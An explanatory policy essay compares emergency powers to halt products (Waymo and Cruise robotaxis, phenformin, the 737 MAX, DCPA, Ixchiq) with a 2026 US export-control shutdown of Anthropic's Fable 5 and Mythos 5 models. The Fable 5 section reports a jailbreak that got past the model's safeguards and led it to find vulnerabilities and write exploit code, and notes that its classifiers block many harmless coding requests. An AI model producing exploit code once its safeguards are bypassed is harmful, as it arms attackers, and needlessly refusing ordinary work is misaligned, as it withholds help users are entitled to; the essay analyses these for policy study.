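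NHTSA began investigating ARC's inflators in 2015, issued an initial decision against them in September 2023 and confirmed it in August 2024, when it estimated their number at about 49 million. That December it held off, saying it needed more information from ARC and the carmakers (Fortune, 2024). Its 2026 recall order on the Chinese inflators was its first in decades, so it had still not issued one against ARC by then. Pitman Arms suggests that the government could win without many victims, but it would have to persuade a judge that a handful of ruptures had a common cause.

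### Tesla and repair by remote update

When a carmaker can fix software over the internet, owners don't have to visit a garage, which nearly eliminates the slowest part of a recall. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because of Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to stay alert. NHTSA had studied hundreds of crashes and concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the cars an online update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver. It had used the same method in February 2023 for more than 360,000 cars with its "Full Self-Driving" software, which could break traffic rules at junctions.

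The Autopilot recall applied the reasoning of the Wheels case to software. Just as GM had told owners not to overload their trucks, Tesla told drivers to pay attention, but it could foresee that many would not. Tesla agreed to the recall but did not accept NHTSA's analysis.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy has worked. It had learned of about 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update, and it noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The completion rate, the usual measure of a recall's success, was close to 100 per cent, but it does not measure whether the remedy works. A completed repair is good evidence that the danger has gone when a dealer replaces a faulty switch with a sound one, but it is weaker evidence when an update is meant to change how a driver or a computer behaves, because the update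 may be installed in every car and still not work.

### Cruise and the missing video

Unlike the federal government, California requires companies to have a permit to run cars without drivers, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend that permit. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of GM. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without drivers.

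The DMV's two main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented how safe they were. The DMV said that on the day after the crash, Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later reported that staff had tried to play all of it, that a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing the end, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with NHTSA about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

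Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay still after such a collision. But the suspension continued, and Cruise had not resumed driverless service in California when GM stopped funding the company in December 2024. A software fix was not enough when the regulator could no longer rely on the company's account of what its cars did. The DMV needed Cruise's own recordings to judge the crash, and a regulator investigating an AI model would similarly depend on the developer's logs.

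### Waymo's repeated repairs

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the longest record of software recalls for a self-driving system. Waymo owns its cars, so it can update them all at once and change where they may go. This makes its fleet the closest equivalent on the road to a hosted AI model.

| Recall | Problem | Vehicles | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | About 3,000 | Violations continued; NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026 |
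| April 2026 | Driving into flooded roads | 3,791 | Interim update already in place when the recall began |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Back on freeways in July; new incidents in November |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No final fix by the end of the month; cars kept off freeways |
| November 2026 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Update reportedly already installed |

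Such a repair can be fast, as in the flood recall. An empty Waymo drove into a flooded road on 20 April, and the company had tightened its weather restrictions across the fleet by the end of that day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The formal recall began four days later.

The school bus recall was less successful. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In September 2025 a Waymo drove around one, which led to a federal investigation. A few weeks later, Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reported that the company's co-chief executive had called this an "edge case", meaning a rare situation at the limits of what the software can handle. Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. But Anews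 reported that most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its investigation happened after the update. Although the repair takes only a day to install, the agency did not open its recall query, a formal check, until 6 November 2026, almost a year after the update.

Waymo's cars had also driven into closed freeway lanes at least 13 times by June 2026, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. The company took the cars off freeways in May while it worked on the software, and let them return in July. According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, three Waymos drove into a construction zone south of San Francisco on 5 November, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. The article also reports that on 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling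 them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets as well.

The DMV acted within a week, although Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It did not have to prove a defect in court first, because Waymo was driving under a DMV permit. It could also limit the order to the dangerous situation. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) links this power to rules from April 2026 that let the DMV restrict part of a driverless company's operations for public safety. Waymo kept serving passengers on ordinary streets, whereas Cruise had lost its whole driverless business in the state.

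The California DMV could ban Waymo's cars from freeways without deciding whether they were safer than human drivers overall, because the ban gave up little of their possible safety benefit. They may well be safer, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that their crash rate per mile was falling. A drug regulator might have weighed that benefit against the risk to road workers.

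Later that month Waymo filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One followed 11 more entries into closed freeway lanes and had no final fix (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*), whereas in July the company decided for itself that its repair was good enough.

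## How can a regulator stop a product at once, before the evidence is complete?

A regulator can stop a product before the evidence is complete if the law lets it act first and hear the maker afterwards. California's ban on driverless Waymos on its freeways was an order of this kind, and US federal agencies have similar powers over drugs, aircraft, pesticides and vaccines. An official who uses such a power judges provisionally whether the product is too dangerous to leave in use until the ordinary procedure is finished.

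### The imminent-hazard power over drugs

Only the Secretary of Health and Human Services, a member of the president's cabinet, may use the imminent-hazard exception in drug law. Congress did not allow the Secretary to delegate the decision, so the head of the FDA can only give advice. After using the exception, the Secretary must offer the drug's maker an expedited hearing.

Section 2.5 of the eCFR's *General Administrative Rulings and Decisions* sets out the FDA's test for stopping a product at once. The evidence must show that the product poses a significant threat to health, that the situation needs correcting immediately to prevent injury, and that the situation should not continue while a hearing is held. The FDA's Commissioner considers how many injuries to expect and how severe and lasting they would be. The agency can therefore act on a forecast, before the expected injury occurs.

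Phenformin, a diabetes drug suspended in 1977, was the first drug to lose its approval as an "imminent hazard" and appears to be still the only one. Congress created this power in 1962, and a Senate report at the time reserved it for exceptional emergencies that the Secretary could not correct by other means. Using it also requires the Secretary, a cabinet member, to take personal responsibility for a medical judgment that experts may still dispute, and most makers give up a drug before the Secretary has to act. According to The Tan Sheet's *FDA "imminent hazard" criteria*, the FDA proposed dropping its definition of the term in 1979 and again in 1996, but kept it because several other provisions use the term.

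### Phenformin

Phenformin lowered blood sugar in adults with diabetes who did not depend on insulin. It could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking the drug off the market. In April 1977 the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned the Secretary, Joseph Califano, to use the emergency power. The FDA began ordinary withdrawal proceedings on 6 May and held a public hearing on the petition a week later. Califano suspended the drug's approvals on 25 July.

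*Forsham v. Califano* (1977), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, sets out his evidence. Norway and Canada had stopped sales, four other countries had reported cases, and several diabetes clinics in major American hospitals no longer used the drug. FDA staff used makers' data, foreign research and hospital reports to estimate that phenformin caused between 0.125 and 2 deaths per 1,000 patients a year, or 4 to 60 deaths a month. Ordinary proceedings could take another six to twelve months, and between 10 and 700 people might die in that time.

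The highest monthly estimate was 15 times the lowest, but Califano did not need a precise figure. He weighed how severe and how likely harm would be while the ordinary proceedings ran, what would happen to patients if they suddenly lost the drug, and whether other measures could protect the public. He also asked whether the ordinary procedure would probably end in withdrawal anyway. This last question is a useful safeguard, because suspending a drug that is likely to survive a full hearing would disrupt treatment for little gain.

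Seven doctors and six patients sued, arguing that an imminent hazard meant a crisis, and that there could be no crisis when much of the data had been available for some time. Judge Corcoran rejected both points. He applied a test from pesticide cases, under which a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the ordinary proceedings is enough. He also found that old data could support an emergency order because the FDA had worked out the size of the risk only after re-examining them.

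The plaintiffs also objected that Califano had given the makers 90 days to end general sales and had arranged a limited supply for the few patients for whom the benefit outweighed the risk. At the FDA's estimated rates, between 12 and 180 people would have died in those 90 days if everyone had kept taking the drug. But the estimates imply that roughly 370,000 people were using it, and most needed time to change treatment. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the arrangement "eminently reasonable", since the Secretary may suspend a drug immediately but does not have to.

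At that stage, the judge considered only whether the plaintiffs were likely to show that Califano's decision was arbitrary. He did not decide whether phenformin was as dangerous as the FDA believed, and he accepted that respectable scientists disagreed. He also refused to end the case in the government's favour, because the parties still disputed important facts. The formal withdrawal hearing was still under way, and the FDA permanently withdrew the drug's approval in 1978.

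Four of the plaintiffs had testified at the public hearing in May. After the suspension, however, only the drug's makers had a right to an expedited hearing, so the doctors and patients had to go to court. Customers of a suspended AI model could be in the same position if only its developer had a right to be heard.

### The 737 MAX and the forecast of 15 crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed. On 7 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond to this kind of failure. The agency also decided that Boeing would have to change the design.

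The FAA then estimated the danger of letting the aircraft fly in the meantime. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the agency's analysis of 3 December predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if Boeing never fixed MCAS. The estimate assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, with the emergency directive in force. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying.

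The House Transportation Committee converted the forecast into one crash every two years, which overstates the risk for the period the FAA had to decide about, because most of the 4,800 aircraft had not been built. The forecast of 15 crashes in 144,000 aircraft-years is equivalent to one crash every 9,600 aircraft-years. If about 400 aircraft flew for the seven months until July, the chance of a crash before the fix was about 2.4 per cent, and the expected number of deaths was just under five. An official who did this calculation might have thought the risk tolerable, although it was very high by the standards of modern airliners.

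But the forecast assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS misfired. There was already evidence against this. Two crews were known to have faced the fault, on consecutive days in the same Lion Air aircraft, and the first landed safely but the second crashed. Neither crew had seen the directive, which might have helped later pilots. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond, long enough to lose the aircraft. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about that test. If one pilot in ten had failed, the forecast would have been ten times as high, and the chance of a crash before July about one in five.

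An FAA spokesman quoted in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* said such analyses tend to overstate risk because they take the most conservative approach. But the assumption about pilots does not look conservative. According to Aerospace America, at a hearing in December 2019 FAA Administrator Steve Dickson defended the decision not to ground the MAX and told the committee the agency had not known the root cause of the crash. In later written answers, he acknowledged that after the crash the FAA knew a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS.

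The forecast supported the FAA's earlier decision that the design had to change. It did not settle whether the aircraft could fly until Boeing finished the repair. That depended on the untested assumption about pilots and on how long the repair would take. Boeing had told pilots in November 2018 that it might take about six weeks.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off. It was the second MAX crash, and the two killed 346 people, according to FlightGlobal. The next day China grounded the aircraft, while the US regulator, the FAA, told other regulators that it had no data on which to act. By 12 March, countries including Australia, Singapore, Britain, France and Germany had also grounded it. Canada and then the United States followed on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage pointed to similarities between the crashes.

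Regulators outside the United States had acted solely on the similarity between the two crashes, in which new aircraft of the same type went down soon after take-off within five months of each other. They accepted a greater chance of being wrong than the FAA did. The FAA's three-day delay in March led to no deaths, but the decision to keep the aircraft flying in December probably led to the deaths of all 157 people on board the Ethiopian flight.

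The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020. Boeing had to change the software so that it compared two sensors, did not activate repeatedly and could not overpower the pilots. Airlines had to separate some wiring, test the sensors, test-fly each aircraft and train pilots in a simulator. European regulators accepted the aircraft in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it in 2023.

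A National Academies review, *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), found gaps in the FAA's guidance on handling uncertainty when officials used such forecasts. The panel made 13 recommendations, and the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with it, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

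### DCPA: an emergency based on a study of rats

DCPA is a weedkiller that farmers used on crops such as broccoli, kale and onions. On 6 August 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced an emergency suspension of every product containing it, the first such action in almost 40 years (EPA, 2024).

In the decisive study, fetal rats had disturbed thyroid hormones at a dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, while their mothers showed no thyroid effects at ten times that dose. In its order, published in the Federal Register (2024), the EPA estimated workers' exposure at up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram a day. Regulators normally want human exposure to stay well below the dose that harms animals. In people, such hormone changes before birth can permanently impair a child's brain development and motor skills.

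In its order, the EPA did not identify any child whom DCPA had harmed, and toxicologists have long debated how well thyroid effects in rats predict effects in people. But the EPA would have learned little by waiting for human cases, because the damage might not be obvious at birth, and when it appeared later, people would be unlikely to connect it with a pesticide.

AMVAC, the only manufacturer, had already stopped sales voluntarily. It proposed smaller amounts per worker, narrower spraying and buffer zones around fields. The EPA replied that it could not enforce a voluntary halt, that farmers still had stocks, and that the proposals left some exposures too high. It acknowledged that growers of kale, green onions and a few other crops had few alternatives, but expected almost no effect on consumers. The order banned use as well as sale, and growers could only return their remaining stocks.

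The evidence the EPA needs to suspend a pesticide depends on how long the next legal step would take. To suspend a pesticide after a hearing, the EPA must show that the risks would probably outweigh the benefits during the time needed to cancel its registration, which it put at 18 months or more for DCPA. To suspend it before any hearing, the EPA must expect serious harm within the three or four months that a suspension hearing would take. Crowell & Moring's *EPA's First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024), a law firm's commentary, calls this a heightened burden. The maker can request an expedited hearing or go straight to a federal court, but the suspension stays in force during the hearing. It lapses after 90 days unless the EPA starts cancellation proceedings.

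The EPA's own delay is harder to reconcile with an emergency. It demanded the study in 2013, received it in August 2022, and published its estimates of human exposure in May 2023. The reasoning in the phenformin case allows an agency to rely on evidence it has held for some time, but that doesn't explain why farm workers had to wait another 15 months for protection. AMVAC gave up the product without contesting the suspension at a hearing, and the EPA cancelled the registrations in October 2024.

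### Ixchiq: a pause, a new label and a suspension

Ixchiq is a vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that causes fever and joint pain, sometimes for months. It contains a live, weakened form of the virus. The FDA gave the French company Valneva accelerated approval for it in November 2023, based on the antibodies that recipients produced. In May 2025 American health agencies recommended pausing its use in people aged 60 and over, after reports of serious illness among older recipients. The FDA lifted that pause on 6 August and changed the label instead. On 22 August, after four new reports, it suspended the licence.

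By then the FDA had more than 20 reports of serious illness resembling chikungunya. One patient had died of brain inflammation, and tests had found the vaccine virus in the fluid around the brain. That finding is much stronger evidence of cause than doctors' reports of heart attacks in patients taking Vioxx could be. The agency added that no trial had yet confirmed the vaccine's benefit, and that Americans rarely catch chikungunya in the United States.

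Valneva objected that three of the four new cases involved people aged 70 to 82 and that the symptoms resembled those in earlier reports. These facts were reasons for an age limit rather than a complete stop. In July the European Medicines Agency had lifted its restriction for older people, while advising doctors to use the vaccine only when the risk of infection was significant. The FDA's best answer was that travellers could use another vaccine, Vimkunya, which contains no live virus.

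The FDA did not need the imminent-hazard power. Its rules for vaccines and similar products let it suspend a licence if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a reason to revoke the licence exists and endangers health. It must then either start revocation proceedings, in which the maker can have a hearing, or hold off on them if the maker agrees to work on the problem. Valneva gave up the American licence in January 2026.

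### Threshold, decision-maker, hearing and return

Each of the four powers has a legal threshold, an official who may use it, some chance for the maker to be heard, and a way for the product to return to use.

| | Threshold | Who may act | Hearing | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenformin | Imminent hazard to public health | The Secretary in person | Expedited, for the makers | Permanent withdrawal; limited supply for a few patients |
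| 737 MAX | Emergency affecting air safety | The head of the FAA | The FAA must promptly open a proceeding; Boeing supported the grounding | Return after 20 months |
| DCPA | Imminent hazard and an emergency | The head of the EPA | Expedited, if the maker asks | Cancellation |
| Ixchiq | Reasonable grounds to believe there is a danger to health | The FDA | During revocation proceedings | Maker gave up the licence |

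These features were weaker in practice. The vaccine rules set no deadline for the hearing, so a suspension can continue for months before anyone outside the agency tests the evidence. The law specified who could ground the 737 MAX, but nobody had to sign a decision to leave it flying. The House committee could not establish which FAA leaders knew about the December forecast. The agency's top safety official, Ali Bahrami, confirmed that "we" had decided the repair could wait, but said he was not familiar with the details of the analysis. Requiring a named official to respond in writing to any such forecast would fix this problem, for AI models as well as aircraft.

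### When the alarm may be false

The argument for acting early is that harm builds up during ordinary proceedings, as it did with phenformin. If the suspicion is wrong, users should lose a good product only until the evidence clears it, but in practice a suspension often becomes permanent. Of these four products, only the 737 MAX came back, and Boeing had thousands of orders that depended on its return. AMVAC and Valneva each gave up a product after an emergency order, before a hearing on the evidence against it.

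A prompt hearing can correct a mistaken suspension only if the maker still thinks the product is worth defending. An AI developer with a newer model almost ready might not contest the suspension of an older one, and its customers would then never learn whether the danger had been real.

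## What happened when the US government forced a frontier model offline in June 2026?

The US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline on 12 June 2026, three days after their release, and let both return within three weeks. It used export law, which is meant to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department gave no reasons in its order and does not appear to have published its evidence since. Much of what outsiders know about the danger therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down.

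### From release to shutdown

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic claimed Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The case for offering Fable 5 to the public therefore depended heavily on its safeguards.

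Anthropic released both models on 9 June. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Agencies had until August to work out the details. Several people told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

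On 12 June officials called Anthropic about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts differ on what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the administration asked the company to fix the fault or pull the model, and that it refused. A person close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. On both accounts, officials first asked for a voluntary removal, as the FDA often does with drugs, though a drug company usually has weeks or months to consider the request.

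At 5.21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This included foreigners inside the United States, other than lawful permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and said the requirement would last "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. A US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg for *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), so Anthropic is not the only source for its existence.

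Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone that evening. Lutnick's restriction on distribution had in effect suspended them worldwide. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

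Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, thus came back first. This is understandable because Anthropic knew who its users were and the government could approve them by name, much as the makers of Tysabri supplied only registered clinics and patients. Semafor also reported a separate US concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern was unrelated to Fable 5's safeguards and may explain why the order covered Mythos 5 at all.

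On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American products need an export licence. It usually does this by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter, but it can also use an "is informed" letter to notify one company privately that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

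Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet applied the restrictions to nearly every foreigner. He did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

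The bigger dispute is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its models. American law recognises two relevant kinds of export: sending an item abroad, and releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, which counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). An Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights probably receives technology, but a customer receives only answers to questions and never sees the weights or the code.

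Harvard Law Review considers it "a considerable stretch" to call that exchange a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat with Claude one.

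Rozenshtein identifies a better argument for the government. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might therefore itself be an export. But this argument covers only particular answers, and Lutnick had blocked all of them. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, and the evidence on that is disputed.

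The government's record also weakens its position. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new power, according to the law firm WilmerHale's commentary *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November BIS issued a rule on remote access anyway, but it covers renting computing power on advanced chips, not putting questions to a model. It also formally removed a Biden administration control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). To stop another hosted model through export law, Commerce would probably have to write another private letter.

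No court appears to have ruled on the question. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued the government on 23 June. Like the patients who lost phenformin, it had no hearing to attend and had to sue. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's claim that losing Fable 5 did it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under export law, and that the models were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some emergency controls on foreign trade. The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which may have left the court little to decide.

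### What the evidence showed

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. Anthropic says the researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and that the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The report is more credible than a rival's complaint would be, because Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic's models went offline.

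Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. It says that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had already described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that other models could do what Fable 5 had done.

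If Anthropic's tests are accurate, Fable 5's behavior in the Amazon report added almost nothing to the danger from models already on the market. The tests don't show how much further the same technique could have gone. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. But administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, and Sacks also described the result in terms of a working cyber weapon. These accounts may refer to different tests, but outsiders cannot check because Commerce gave no technical details and Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government.

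The fullest official account came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. He also said other departments had not reviewed the order beforehand because an "is informed" letter does not require it.

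CAISI's view is known only through Anthropic, which says the centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had a commercial reason to report this, but misquoting a government agency on the day the controls ended would have been reckless. If Anthropic's account is fair, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick intervened. They might still have considered the bypass serious, and a published evaluation would settle whether they did.

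### The terms of return

Anthropic trained a new safeguard classifier to block the technique that Amazon had reported. By Anthropic's own measurement, it does so more than 99 per cent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to make it less likely that a dangerous one would get through. The repair's new classifier flags even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how many. If the company was right about the evidence, the repair mostly blocks work that weaker models will do anyway. But if the government was right that the bypass allowed far more, blocking this one technique gives little assurance that the next will be blocked.

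The other conditions concerned Anthropic's conduct. The company promised to:

- give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, and lend staff to help test them
- notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- share new safeguards so that officials can test them independently
- provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint security research.

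It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. In a letter of 30 June, quoted in a Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Lutnick said in a public post that neither model needed an export licence any longer (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Yet Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government before offering Mythos 5 to more of its American and foreign partners. This left an informal restriction in place, and its terms are harder for outsiders to see or challenge than those of the formal one.

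### The same seven points in drugs, cars and AI

| | Drugs | Cars | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reports of side effects; trial results | Complaints from owners; reports from makers | A report from an investor and supplier |
| Evidence | New evidence that raises serious questions about safety | More than a trivial number of failures, or fewer if a vital part fails | No public standard or finding |
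| Burden of proof | On the maker, once the FDA has raised serious questions | On the government, in court | On Anthropic in practice |
| Who decides | The FDA; in an emergency, the Health Secretary | NHTSA, then a judge if the maker refuses | The Commerce Secretary |
| Speed | Often years; about three months after a petition for phenformin | Days for a software fix; years if the maker resists | Three days after release |
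| Remedy | From a new label to withdrawal | Usually a free repair | A licence requirement that led to a full shutdown |
| Return | New evidence or agreed conditions | After a repair | Private negotiation |

The licence requirement put Anthropic in roughly the position of a drug maker after the FDA has raised serious questions about its drug. Lutnick might have met that standard, since a credible report of a bypass raises a serious question about any model that is safe to sell only because of its safeguards. But the FDA has to put its questions in writing so that the maker can answer them, whereas Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence when it shut the models down. Congress has also never placed the burden of proof on AI developers, as it has on drug makers.

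Under vehicle law, the government would have had a harder time forcing Fable 5 offline. It would not have needed to show that anyone had been harmed, as Pitman Arms showed, and a jailbreak would probably count as foreseeable misuse under the Wheels test. But Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so its defence would have resembled GM's over the X-cars. A judge would have wanted to know whether Fable 5 was worse than its competitors, and Commerce has published no such comparison.

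The order's scope was also a poor match for the danger. California's ban on driverless Waymos covered only freeways, where the cars were failing. Lutnick instead restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone intends a cyberattack. The order kept a Canadian developer from using the model to write legal software but, on its face, left it available to an American criminal. Export law concerns who receives a technology, so it gave him no obvious way to bar only the dangerous use.

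### The case for acting fast

The speed of the order is easier to defend. If the officials were right about the bypass, anyone with an account might have been able to obtain attack tools, and a public hearing could have publicized the weakness before Anthropic fixed it. A mistaken shutdown also does less harm when the product is a hosted model, because the company can restore it within hours and regulators don't have to wait years for trial results to learn whether a new classifier works. A Commerce Department spokesman told Semafor that the government had acted diligently "in just two weeks". By comparison, the 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months.

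Even a short shutdown did some harm, including to security. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, allied governments were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, and they lost it without warning. The case for acting first also assumes that someone will review the decision afterwards. Phenformin's makers had a right to an expedited hearing. Anthropic could apply for licences and negotiate, but its customers could not.

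### What the critics want changed

Most critics object more to the lack of rules than to the idea of a government stopping a model. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Rozenshtein, who finds the legal basis for the order plausible, wants Congress to decide whether frontier models should need licences and, if so, to set standards. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked about his evidence, whether other models could do the same things, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the restriction. An FDA withdrawal notice and the hearing that follows would routinely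 answer most of these questions.

The Atlantic Council proposes that CAISI evaluate models and that BIS restrict them only after CAISI issues a written finding. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The shutdown lasted 19 days, so the time limit would not have ended it, but it might have strengthened Anthropic's position in the talks. The proposed finding is more questionable because it would have to show "broad, ongoing harm". That test is stricter than the one for phenformin, which required only a substantial likelihood of serious harm. Three days after release, even a very dangerous model might not have harmed anyone yet.

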